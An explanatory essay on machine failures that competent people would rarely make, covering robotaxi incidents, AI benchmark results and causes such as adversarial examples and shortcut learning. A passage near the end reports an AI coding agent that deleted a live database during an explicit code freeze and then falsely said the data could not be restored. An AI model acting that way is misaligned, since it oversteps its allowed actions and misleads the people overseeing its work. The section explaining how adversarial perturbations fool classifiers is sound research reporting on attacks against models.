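# Non-humanlike blunders and trust in autonomous systems

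## What is a non-humanlike blunder?

A non-humanlike blunder is a failure that a competent, attentive person would almost never make in the same situation. Any machine that does work people also do can make one, but driverless cars provide the clearest examples. A driverless car that enters a work zone closed off with cones has made a non-humanlike blunder, because very few drivers can imagine doing that, at least while sober and looking at the road. Braking too late when a child darts out from behind a parked vehicle is a more humanlike failure, since most drivers can imagine doing the same.

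Cars run by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, have done both. In January 2026, one struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. In June, the company recalled more than 3,800 vehicles after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The cars have an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that do all the driving without a human, at least under stated conditions.

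A non-humanlike blunder need not be frequent, because the definition depends on how often people would fail, not how often the machine does. Thirteen work-zone entries are few for a fleet of thousands, but each can still be a blunder. Speech-recognition software that mishears every tenth word on a crackling phone line errs constantly, but these errors aren't non-humanlike blunders because a human listener would also make them constantly.

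A blunder's severity is also separate from how humanlike it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 elementary questions. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. Several models got it wrong, an absurd but harmless mistake. The Santa Monica crash injured a child, yet it may well have been the more humanlike failure.

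A blunder can be non-humanlike even when its cause is known. ABC7 attributed the work-zone entries to a software glitch, and the recall was a software fix, but that explanation does not make the entries any more like something an alert driver would do. Conversely, people make plenty of ordinary mistakes that they cannot explain. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a critique of loose talk about "interpretable" algorithms, points out that people have none of the transparency that critics want from machines.

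Impaired driving is the hardest of these related cases to distinguish from a non-humanlike blunder. Drunk, sleeping and texting drivers do drive into closed lanes, so the comparison has to be with a human who is fit to drive and paying attention. A drunk driver's error has a familiar, temporary cause that usually affects the rest of the driving too. A robotaxi can pass a closure sign after an hour of faultless driving, without any earlier problem that a passenger could have noticed. If human crash statistics include drunk and drowsy drivers, a machine can have a better record than the average human and still make errors that no sober, attentive driver makes.

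### Which person, and which situation?

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that performance "at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point in definitions of artificial general intelligence, because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and the tools they have to hand. The same problem arises in road safety, where the usual remedy is to name a reference driver, the real or modelled human whose performance a standard uses as its yardstick.

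Whether the Santa Monica crash counts as a blunder depends heavily on which human driver the car is compared with. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account by federal crash investigators, places the crash at about 8:30 a.m. in a school zone, with nobody in the car and the child crossing midblock. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Waymo's defence that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a fully attentive human driver in the company's computer model hits the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy of the modelled driver's. By that standard, the car did not blunder. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety and an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers to compare the car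 with a careful, competent driver. He told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes but old drivers have much better safety records.

Changing the driver also changes when the account of the crash begins. If it begins when the child emerges from behind a double-parked SUV, only reaction time counts. When NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry, it also considered the school drop-off hours, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The car had just let a passenger out in front of the school. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the mere presence of schoolchildren at drop-off time called for extra caution from any driver, human or not.

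By Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped short of the child if it had approached at just under 16 mph instead of 17 and braked equally hard over the same distance. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, which here was at least 17² − 6², or 253, the square of about 15.9. The same facts can therefore support either praise for the car's superb braking or criticism of its poor foresight. But poor foresight would make the crash a non-humanlike blunder only if nearly all competent drivers would have driven past the school more slowly, and no model of reaction times can settle whether they would.

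Descriptions can also go wrong by adopting the machine's terms. Lipton mentions image classifiers that mislabel a picture after someone has altered it too slightly for a person to see, and calls these mistakes a human wouldn't make. That is true if the situation is described as "a photograph of a dog", but a person given only the grid of numbers that the classifier receives could only guess. The sensible rule is to describe what a person in the same place could see and know, starting early enough to include any warnings. In the recall cases, the robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. If the signs had blown over on an unlit road, many attentive people might have driven in too.

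### Three hard cases

Drivers in some places flash their headlights to give way, and in others to signal that they are coming through. A visitor may misread the flash, and so may a robotaxi developed abroad. The mistake is a blunder if we compare the robotaxi with a local driver, but not if we compare it with a competent visitor. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) offers a parallel from language, in which a native speaker may take a foreigner's slip in "basic" grammar as a sign of poor education, even though the grammar is basic only to someone who grew up with the language. The visitor therefore seems the fairer comparison when judging the robotaxi's general competence. The local driver is the fairer comparison when deciding whether a company may run taxis in a city, since the company chose the city and had time to learn its habits.

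A crash that only faster-than-human reactions could have prevented is not a non-humanlike blunder. Suppose the Santa Monica car had braked late and hit the child at 14 mph. Its engineers would rightly call that a malfunction, because the car can react faster. But if Waymo's model is right, an attentive human driver would also have hit the child at that speed, so the failure would not be non-humanlike. A regulator may still want machines to react as fast as they can, but would need a separate justification for demanding superhuman performance.

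People do make some mistakes, but only rarely. "Almost never" has no natural cut-off, so the best one can do is count how many people make the mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux define the human difficulty of a task as the share of people who fail it. A human-easy task is one that nearly all people get right, though the exact share required is a choice.

A visual test from July 2026 shows how awkward the choice can be. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting shapes and tangled loops, while the best of six AI models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 items. On one of the shape-counting tasks, the people missed one item in five, so that task is hardly human-easy. On several others they missed none, but they made only 15 attempts at each, and no misses in 15 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18% (at 95% confidence).

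A pattern of errors can be clearly non-humanlike even when no single error in it is. If people miss one item in 25, a single miss by a machine is not a blunder. But GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, each with five items, and someone who misses one item in 25 by chance would miss five in a row only about once in ten million tries. The threshold for a blunder would have to be much lower on the road, since a person who entered one closed road in 25 would soon lose their licence.

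### Jagged performance and error profiles

Machines that fail at tasks people find easy are often very good at others. Their performance is called jagged when they fail at some things people find easy but succeed at things people find hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the image of jaggedness to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and degraded it on others that looked similar. According to the paper, jaggedness is hard to cope with because the weak spots are local and opaque, so a model can answer one question crisply and then get a closely related one wrong with equal confidence.

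Non-humanlike blunders are possible because difficulty depends on who attempts the task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) separates human difficulty from a model's own difficulty, which it measures by the model's expected success rate on a question. The two can be unrelated. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right and people got 67%, but the share of people who failed a problem did not predict whether the model would fail it.

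The gaps have narrowed a good deal since ChatGPT 3.5, which is long obsolete. In Kelly and colleagues' test of November 2026, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the elementary questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. Models of this generation have also performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest. The test shows that such failures still exist, but it overstates how often they occur in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong and kept only those where failure would look absurd.

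An accuracy score doesn't show any of this. A system's error profile gives a fuller description, covering how often it errs, where it errs and what its errors are like. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on abilities that AI tests fail to measure, treats jaggedness as a problem of "failure type" as well as of failure. The kind of error matters separately because people also fail hard tasks, but only in certain ways. A doctor may mistake one rare disease for another, but not for something that isn't a disease. Dreyfuss and Raux capture this in a chatbot's answers by measuring both a question's difficulty and the share of reasonable people who would misunderstand it the way the chatbot did. Philosophers have a related concept, strange error, for a machine misjudgement so far from human judgement that it would seem bizarre in a person.

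### Trust, reliance and acceptability

Trust is a belief or attitude about a system, while reliance is actual use of it. A commuter can distrust robotaxis and still take one because it is raining. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found a gap between the two in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment in which 577 American adults saw an AI tool make mistakes on either simple or complex diagrams. Mistakes on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more, but made no significant difference to how much money they bid for a chance to use the tool. The paper also mentions the calculator, which people rely on without hesitation even though it is nothing like a person.

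Acceptability is a decision by a society or its legal institutions about whether a system may operate and on what terms. NHTSA's inquiry into the Santa Monica crash concerns whether the Waymo car showed appropriate caution near a school. Nobody could determine that from how confident passengers are in Waymo.

One of two disputed claims about non-humanlike blunders is that they reduce trust in a system more than other failures that do the same harm. Lipton made an early, related suggestion that a model may count as trustworthy if it is right and wrong on the same inputs as people, because handing it control would not be expected to make results worse. If it errs on inputs that people get right, there may always be a benefit to keeping a human supervisor. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) read this as a prediction that users will accept systems whose mistakes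 resemble their own, and note that Lipton offered no empirical evidence for it. Lipton's own argument is a good one about supervision, because a supervisor who shares the machine's blind spots will not catch the errors they cause. It does not show that people will trust a machine more if it has human blind spots, which only experiments can test.

The claim about standards is that regulators should limit such blunders separately, instead of counting them in the overall rate of harm. This conflicts with relying on positive risk balance alone, the requirement that a system cause less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. The claims about trust and standards could each be true without the other. People may lose trust in a system because of odd failures even if those failures don't justify it, and passengers may accept a failure that a regulator has good reason to forbid.

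## Which mistakes have driverless cars made that an attentive driver would not?

The best-documented non-humanlike blunder by a driverless car came at the end of a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, after earlier stages that were more ordinary. The empty car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. Most of the facts come from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. A law firm, Quinn Emanuel, wrote the part about the company's dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Cruise hired both firms, so the findings in its favour need more caution than those against it.

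### The Cruise crash

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. In that time the car sped up from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was right, but she then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph without braking first.

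The Cruise car's software was tracking the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other. The Nissan carried the woman on its hood and roof, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead. The Cruise car sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph, having barely slowed. Its left front wheel ran over her before it stopped.

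The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then started moving again with the woman underneath. It dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and finally stopped nearly nine seconds after first hitting her.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Just before the impact, the car's lidars (laser sensors) could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the collision software wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder routine in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not classify the spot as a stopping place, and the car drove on.

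The dragging ended because the woman's body held the car back enough to make a wheel spin, and the mismatch between the wheel-speed sensors eventually triggered a stop. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

### Which stages could a person have matched?

Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists five mistakes the Cruise car made and thinks a human driver might have done much the same in four of them. The car probably broke a California traffic rule by speeding up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the Nissan's driver sped up too. Nobody at Cruise called the emergency services, but a bystander did, and a driver in shock might also have left the call to someone else.

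The car also failed to react when the Nissan hit the woman in the next lane. Koopman finds this barely defensible as something a human might do "if not paying attention to the adjacent lane". That defence is weak if the comparison is with an attentive driver. Exponent was more lenient and thought some reasonable drivers would notice the first collision and brake, while others would miss it because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen, or would see it and not react.

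The late braking is easier to judge, because Exponent gave figures for it. To avoid the woman completely, the car had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. People take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so a driver who waited until she landed could not have stopped in time. A driver who reacted to the first collision had longer, since the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. That driver would have had to react within about 2.1 seconds to stop short of her. This is possible but quick, since Exponent estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The car was therefore slow to brake for a computer, but an attentive driver could have made the same mistake.

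Koopman objects in the 2024 paper that Exponent keeps changing the standard of comparison. Exponent treats the car as a highly proficient robot that can rely on its own predictions when it speeds up towards a pedestrian, but compares it with a reasonable human when it brakes late. The complaint is fair and applies to any crash report that uses a new reference driver for each stage.

The last stage, though, was a mistake whichever reference driver the car is compared with. Exponent itself concluded that an alert, attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver would have seen the woman on the hood and felt the wheel go over her. Even Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona noticed, though their video was slightly delayed. According to the company's interview notes, one of them recalled seeing her flung onto the hood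 and being able to "see and hear the bumps". Her lower legs stayed in view of one of the car's cameras throughout.

People do sometimes drag a pedestrian under a car, usually because they are fleeing or don't know anyone is there. The Nissan's driver fled this crash. The Cruise car moved off because it was carrying out a routine meant to reduce risk, even though its sensors had picked up plenty of evidence that somebody was underneath.

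The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a later paper by Koopman. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits. The company then recalled 950 vehicles, lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its workforce.

All this was a reaction to how Cruise disclosed the dragging as well as to the dragging itself. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company briefed regulators the next day, but the staff at most of those meetings did not mention it. They played a video, sometimes over a faltering internet connection, and relied on it to show what had happened. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent to mislead, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Koopman thinks the poor disclosure was arguably the main reason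 Cruise had to shut down its operations.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars drove into freeway work zones, but these incidents are a clearer example than the Cruise crash in that no reckless driver caused them and Waymo had several chances to correct the problem.

The official account of the June recall is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted. It describes 13 entries into construction zones, in two groups. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. After that, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

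Waymo attributed the May entries into construction zones to software that failed to recognise the zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, the car may have detected the cones and still driven through them to get away from something else. An attentive person might also swerve through cones to avoid a crash, but would then slow down and look for a way out. The recall, however, describes cars driving through construction zones "at speed".

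Elliot Slade, who told CBS News he was riding with his fiancée, was one of the passengers in May. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post in which Slade described the car going through cones, swerving around huge trucks and speeding away from the police. A frightened passenger's account can't replace the car's data, but it gives an idea of what a human driver would have had to ignore, since Slade could see the cones and trucks and hear the sirens from the passenger seats.

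Waymo's new software was supposed to recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16 and resumed some freeway driving on June 25. It returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July.

After the repair, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 6, Waymo updated the software again so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, as Wilkins reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three cars entered closed lanes that week on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

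That makes 24 entries from April to November, 15 of them on just three days. Such clustering is to be expected when the same software drives every car, because a car will probably make the same mistake at a closure as the one before it. The count of 24 therefore overstates how many separate mistakes the software made, although each car that entered a closure was a new danger to the people working there.

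It is hard to compare Waymo's error rate with that of attentive drivers without knowing how many closures its cars encountered, including those they handled correctly, and how often human drivers make the same mistakes when they are neither drunk nor distracted. Without these figures, the case for calling the mistakes in these entries non-humanlike rests on how obvious the warnings were. The case is strongest for the cars that drove between cones and a little weaker for those that missed a ramp sign, which an attentive person could more easily overlook.

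### The police traffic break and California's order

The day after the Burlingame entry, a Waymo car tried to pass the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

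The traffic break may be the best test of all the Waymo cases, because many human drivers have never seen one either. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering one soon after moving to California and not knowing what it was. Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway, assuming that an officer swerving with lights on "probably isn't looking for a race". An attentive driver can handle a traffic break without knowing its name or having a rule for it.

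On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) adds that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the freeways. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV did not need an injury to act, and it gave weight to the similar entries that had continued after earlier restrictions and repairs.

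Within a week, Waymo had stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order applied only to California. It had been driving on them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had forced the company to halt freeway rides in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

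On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other was for the closed lanes. Waymo had no software fix for that problem, so its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a fix, and California's restriction still appeared to be in force in early December.

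Police and road crews plan their movements assuming that the lane behind them is empty. A car that enters it creates a danger even if it steers perfectly, because a worker may step out without looking. Hogan reasonably doubts that the attempt to pass the police would have ended very badly, because Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things.

### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses and drove into floodwater, according to official recall documents. These mistakes are less clearly non-humanlike, since people make both fairly often.

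American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop, or begin to stop, and then drive on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passings by then. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one of them, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Nobody reported an injury, and Waymo updated the software.

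State school-transport officials estimate that human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. Most of these drivers are presumably impatient or not looking. It would be strange for an attentive person to notice the bus, stop for it correctly, and then drive off with the lights still flashing and a child in the road.

The most humanlike of these mistakes was driving into floodwater. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and went in anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. A careful driver would have turned around, but people make this mistake too, and driving instructors have to warn them about it. Drivers drown every year because they saw a flooded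 road, judged it passable and drove in slowly.

Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It did much the same with closed freeway lanes in November. Both measures reduced how often the cars would meet a problem that the software still couldn't reliably handle. This is a sensible stopgap, but it means that fewer incidents wouldn't prove the cars had got better at handling these conditions.

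### What the crash rates show

Waymo's overall crash record looks very good. In June 2026 the company was reporting more than 170 million driverless miles and 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. By September, Rivers notes, Waymo was reporting a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

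These are the company's own comparisons. Its researchers have also published some in journals, with more detail on the method and the uncertainty. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. They separately analyzed crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. They estimated an 85% reduction in the last of these, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even a 40% reduction would be a large improvement.

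American companies have to report driverless crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check much of Waymo's count, and the company's involvement is not a good reason to dismiss the results. The human side of the comparison is harder because it depends on police records, adjustments for unreported crashes, and matching the kinds of road. Waymo finished those 56.7 million miles before it opened freeways to passengers in November 2025, so the results don't show how the cars cope with freeway construction.

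Death rates are harder to compare than injury rates because deaths are much rarer. In the United States, about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven, which works out to about two deaths in 170 million miles. A robotaxi fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would still have about a 13% chance of driving that far without a death. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death, or nearly 400 million miles with one.

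The national rate is also a lenient benchmark for a city taxi, because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more often. The right benchmark for city streets is probably lower, so robotaxis would need more miles to show they beat it. In the essay on statistical safety, Koopman concludes that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are even as safe as human drivers when it comes to deaths. I think the large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely but not certain, because the crashes that kill may differ from those that injure.

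These crash rates don't include the 24 closed-lane entries, the traffic break or the school bus incidents, because none ended in a collision. A car can therefore have an excellent crash record and still keep driving into places where people are working. Even a fatal entry might barely affect that record, since one road worker's death in 170 million miles would be 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, half the national average for human drivers.

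Robotaxis that beat the human benchmark still benefit the public, because they may replace some of the drunk and drowsy drivers whose crashes are included in that benchmark.

### A deleted database

Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers using miles driven, police reports and a long record of human crashes. No similar data exist for software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, although they also make mistakes that would seem bizarre in a competent worker.

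In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when Lemkin tried it. He posted screenshots of the exchange, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

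Engineers delete live databases too, so the deletion alone would not make the Replit agent's mistake a non-humanlike blunder. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was working late on a fault and erased data from the main database server after mistaking it for another machine. But the Replit agent acted during a freeze that Lemkin had spelled out repeatedly in plain English. It is much harder to imagine a competent engineer who meant no harm doing that.

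Nobody can say how much less often engineers wipe a live database than agents do. A fair comparison would need the number of times each had the chance to do so, with similar access and instructions. Companies seldom publish the deletions, let alone the occasions when nothing was deleted. Many companies also require a second person's approval before a newcomer can delete live data, so if engineers rarely make this mistake, it is partly because of such precautions.

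## Why do machines fail where people do not?

A machine may fail at a task that people find easy because it is sensitive to details people can't see, relies on a cue that worked only in training, has never encountered the situation before, or lacks knowledge that people take for granted. One blunder can have several of these causes. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers can show the same picture to people and to a neural network, which is software that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights.

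### Changes too small to see

In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda that a leading network of the time labelled correctly and changed its pixels by about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. A person could see no difference, but the network now labelled the picture a gibbon. An adversarial example is an input, like this one, designed to make a model err.

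Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such images fool networks because networks are too linear. Even a classifier that only multiplies and adds has the same weakness if it has enough inputs. The images were already known, and the usual guess had been that networks were too nonlinear, meaning that their output could jump abruptly between two nearly identical inputs.

Suppose a classifier takes n numbers from a picture, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

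score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the score is above zero, the label is "gibbon". Now let each input change by at most e. Raising an input by e adds e times its weight to the score, and if the weight is negative, lowering the input by e raises the score by the same amount. When every input changes in whichever direction raises the score, the total shift is

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The total shift in the score equals e times the mean absolute weight times n. With e = 0.01, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and 10,000 inputs, each input contributes about 0.001, but together they shift the score by 10. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, moving from −5 to +5 raises the probability of "gibbon" from 0.7% to 99.3%.

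Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, they typically move the score by about 0.1 instead of 10. This is why ordinary camera noise doesn't make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. The effect of deliberately chosen changes also grows with the number of inputs, and even a small colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, much more than in the panda image, but people could still read the digits easily.

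The sum is exact for a linear classifier. A deep network is not linear overall, so the explanation works only if the network is almost linear near a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks were less linear in the direction of an adversarial change than in a random direction. The linear account therefore can't be the full explanation for deep networks, though it does show how tiny changes can add up to a large one.

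Engineers can also train a network on correctly labeled adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. In the 2014 experiments, this cut one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

Adversarial examples show that a machine may treat two pictures very differently even when a person can't tell them apart. They probably don't cause most driverless blunders, and nobody had doctored the cones that Waymo's cars drove between. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers that these examples fool to a "Potemkin village", because they work well on ordinary data but fail on inputs that were improbable in training.

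### Cues that predict the label but mean nothing to people

A network learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data, whether or not it would make sense to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traces adversarial examples to "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the label well, but people can't interpret them and a slight change to the picture can destroy or reverse them.

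"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers altered pictures slightly so that a network misclassified them, then changed each label to match the mistake. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. Yet a new network trained on them could classify ordinary photographs. The altered dog pictures must have contained patterns that really do go with cats, even though no person could see them.

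Researchers still disagree about how useful or strange these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural features, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are linked to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images don't use predictive patterns and instead exploit a weakness in one network. These explanations are compatible, because different images may work in different ways.

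Other misleading cues are easy to see. When Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose photographs of cats and dogs for an experiment, they excluded those with large green lawns because nearly all showed dogs. A network trained on the full collection could score well by treating grass as evidence of a dog, and might then mislabel a cat on a lawn. This is shortcut learning, in which a system learns a rule that works on its training data, and often on similar test data, but not elsewhere. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes earlier findings that networks gave the same object different labels in different surroundings.

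The shortcut can be as small as a single pixel. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) describes an experiment in which every picture in a category had one pixel that identified the category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to classify them by that pixel and ignored everything else.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, and points to related problems in animal psychology and education. For example, a pupil who memorises answers from past chemistry exams is taking a shortcut. But the pupil knows they are supposed to be learning chemistry, whereas an image classifier has only the labels to tell it what to learn. Testing the classifier on pictures from the same collection can't reveal the problem, because a shortcut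 such as relying on the lawn in the background works on those pictures too.

### Situations missing from training

Many kinds of odd events happen in driving, each rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 kinds and each occurs on average once in ten million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles will meet about 100 odd events of about 95 different kinds, leaving about 905 kinds it has never met. In the next million miles, about 90 of the 100 odd events will be of kinds it had not met in the first million. A fleet can therefore gather enormous experience and still keep running into things for the first time.

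Training a machine on one unusual kind of input may not prepare it for a close variant. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent coloured geometric patterns over photographs. Networks trained on some of these patterns coped better with patterns of a different structure, but did not improve on patterns in new colours.

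Six people tried a simplified version of the test, sorting pictures into ten categories. They averaged more than 93% correct even under the heaviest pattern, while several networks began to do much worse under the lightest. Six is a small group, but the task was plainly easy for them, even though they, like the networks, had presumably seen few pictures covered by coloured patterns like these.

Rarity alone therefore can't explain why machines fail and people don't. People cope with new situations because of things they learned elsewhere.

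### Knowledge that people bring with them

Small children know that a ball that rolls behind a sofa is still there. Drivers rely on the same knowledge when a cyclist disappears behind a lorry. A driver who had felt the bumps in the Cruise crash would have realised that the woman must be under the car. Sensors can't provide this knowledge by themselves, because they no longer detect the object once it is hidden. Designers have to build it into the software, or the software has to learn it from examples.

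Drivers also know a lot about other people's purposes, so they stay behind a police car that is swerving to slow traffic, even if they have never seen a traffic break before. Software that treats the police car as just another moving object may look for a gap to get past it.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives some idea of how often AI models fail because they lack such knowledge. It classified 8,573 failed first attempts at picture questions that require intuitive visual reasoning. In 41%, the model was wrong about something the picture did not show directly, such as an earlier event, a quantity hidden behind an obstacle or a person's motive. In another 53%, it was wrong about something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it was facing. Only 5% were errors of logic after the model had the facts right.

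These percentages come from general-purpose models answering questions, so they don't apply to robotaxis. But they suggest that a model that reasons very well can still fail because it misperceives the scene.

### Do adversarial changes affect people?

All this makes machine errors seem to come from a kind of perception that people don't share at all. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing 38 people pictures for only about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. The viewers then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

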